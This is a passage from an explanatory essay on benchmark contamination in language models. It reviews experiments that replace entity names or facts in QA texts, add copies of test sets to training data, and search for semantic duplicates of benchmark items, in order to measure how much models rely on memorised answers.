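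Names taken from other answers are as familiar to the model as the originals, so the first drop in accuracy comes mostly from the model no longer being able to use what it knew about the original names. Any further drop comes from unfamiliar names. BERT's share of exactly correct answers was as follows.

| Dataset | Original names | Names from other answers | Names from databases | Random letters |
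|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2% | 78.7% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Natural Questions | 64.4% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| SearchQA | 69.5% | 53.6% | 50.2% | 23.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.4% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 25.4% |

Familiar replacements barely lower scores on the first three datasets, but scores on the last two, SearchQA and TriviaQA, fall by 14 to 16 points. Yan and colleagues trace the difference to how the datasets were built. For the first three, annotators marked the answer in a passage. SearchQA and TriviaQA pair a question with web text that contains the answer but may not support it. A model trained on such pairs often has to rely on what it already knows about the name. Cloze questions made automatically from news have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues judged a quarter of their CNN sample effectively unanswerable.

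Comparing two models shows why knowledge of the original names needs to be separated from trouble with strange ones. On SearchQA, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, two successors to BERT, started at about 74% and 73%, and each lost about 13 points when the original names were replaced with names from other answers. When the names were replaced with random letters, RoBERTa fell to 21.0% but SpanBERT only to 41.5%. The two models relied about equally on knowledge of the original names, but SpanBERT coped much better with strange ones. With only the random-letter test, RoBERTa would have seemed to remember far more than SpanBERT.

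The choice of real names as replacements also affects scores. On TriviaQA, substituting names from databases lowered BERT's score by 36 points when the answer was a place, the largest drop, and by 19 when it was a person. BERT scored eight to ten points lower when people were given Chinese names in Roman letters than when they were given American names. A benchmark builder who picks unusual names may therefore mistake a drop caused by the names themselves for a sign that the model had relied on memory.

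Even the first drop doesn't measure only lost knowledge. Putting one real person's name into another's life story produces false statements, and knowing the second person may mislead the reader.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by replacing real facts with invented ones. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten fictional versions of every article, changing names, dates and quantities. To keep each version coherent, they required casualties to add up to the stated total, events to stay in order and lifespans to be plausible. A language model drafted names, and the researchers checked online that the names did not already exist. Fifteen people spent about 200 hours correcting the material and changed almost half of the questions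 and answers.

All nine models did slightly worse on the invented articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, GPT-OSS 120B from 93.7% to 90.3%, and OLMo-3 7B Think, which dropped the most, from 80.9% to 75.6%. A small drop can still mean many more errors for a strong model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made nearly 1.8 times as many.

Tighidet and colleagues then checked whether the models were reciting remembered facts. When a model failed a reasoning question on an invented article, its wrong answer matched the true answer from the real article only 1% to 3% of the time. They conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the failures. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the models worked out their answers to the original questions. A model needs a cue to answer from memory, and a moon programme with invented names, dates and crews may not trigger its memory of Apollo. The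 model could then answer the original question from memory and give an unrelated wrong answer to the invented version.

The models were less accurate when only some of the names and numbers were replaced than when all of them were. For the three models charted in the paper's main text, accuracy fell until about half the names and numbers were new, then partly recovered. Half-changed articles contain familiar names attached to false facts, a conflict that complete replacement avoids.

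The experiment has no version with familiar but misplaced names, so it cannot show how much of its three-point gap comes from lost memory and how much from unfamiliar names. It does use the same questions in both versions. Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, CofCa, for using different questions for its real and invented texts, because those differences could have caused the gap it reported. Builders can also write texts from scratch, as NeoQA did in 2025 with generated news events. A model cannot remember these texts unless it has been trained on them, but they have no original version against which to measure a drop in score.

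### How much exposure it takes

Searches of real training data can't show what a model would have scored without the overlap. To measure the effect directly, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, for *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, to the training text. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the share of problems solved. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached their ceiling with the most copies. By then the test set was a substantial part of the training text, as 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's.

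Rewording the problems, or changing the numbers in them, eliminated the gain. Schaeffer and colleagues take this to mean that the models had memorised the exact text. That was almost inevitable for models of this size, because without contamination they solved almost none of the problems and had no mathematical ability for the extra copies to improve.

These numbers are hard to apply to cloze tests. A solution to a competition problem is many words long, and one mistake can ruin it, while a cloze answer is a single word. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct solutions, and even one copy clearly affected it. In a cloze test, a small increase in the probability of the right name can put it ahead of the others. However, training on more fresh text reduced the advantage, and commercial models are trained on far more text than these were.

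Research on books also links memorization to the number of copies. Chang and colleagues searched Google for ten-word phrases from each novel and compared the number of results with how often GPT-4 restored missing names. Phrases from *Alice* returned 2,590 results on average, and GPT-4 restored 98% of the names. For *Anne of Green Gables*, the figures were 279 and 54%. The correlation between the two measures was 0.74 for books published before 1928. A self-published novel from BookCorpus may exist in only a few copies, which would explain why GPT-3 gained so little from having LAMBADA's sources in its training data.

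These figures count exact copies. Searches for shared runs of words miss *semantic duplicates*, which are texts with the same content in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. A program turned each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a language model judged whether the closest pairs were equivalent. Although they searched only 1% of the main training text, along with all of the data for the later training stages, they found equivalents for 77.5% of the problems in a competitive programming test and for every problem in a test of simple Python tasks.

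To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 further on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten versions of murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. The model solved 66.4% of the mysteries whose rewritten versions it had seen, compared with 50.0% for the same model after clean training. (The paper's text gives the advantage as 12 points, but its table shows 16.) It solved 54.4% of the mysteries it had not seen in any form, a gain of about four points. A second model, Qwen3, gained 12 points on the seen mysteries and did not improve on the unseen ones.

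Spiesberger and colleagues call the dose realistic, but they took it from the Python tasks, where short exercises naturally resemble one another. They found no semantic duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows the effect rewritten versions can have if they are present, but gives less evidence of how often they are.

They tested no cloze benchmark, but a search for matching text would probably miss some news questions whose answers a model has already read. Many outlets report the same event in their own words, which made Who-did-What possible. A model may never have seen the CNN page about Jeremy Clarkson but still have read in dozens of other reports that the producer was Oisin Tymon. A search for 13 matching words would mark that question as clean.
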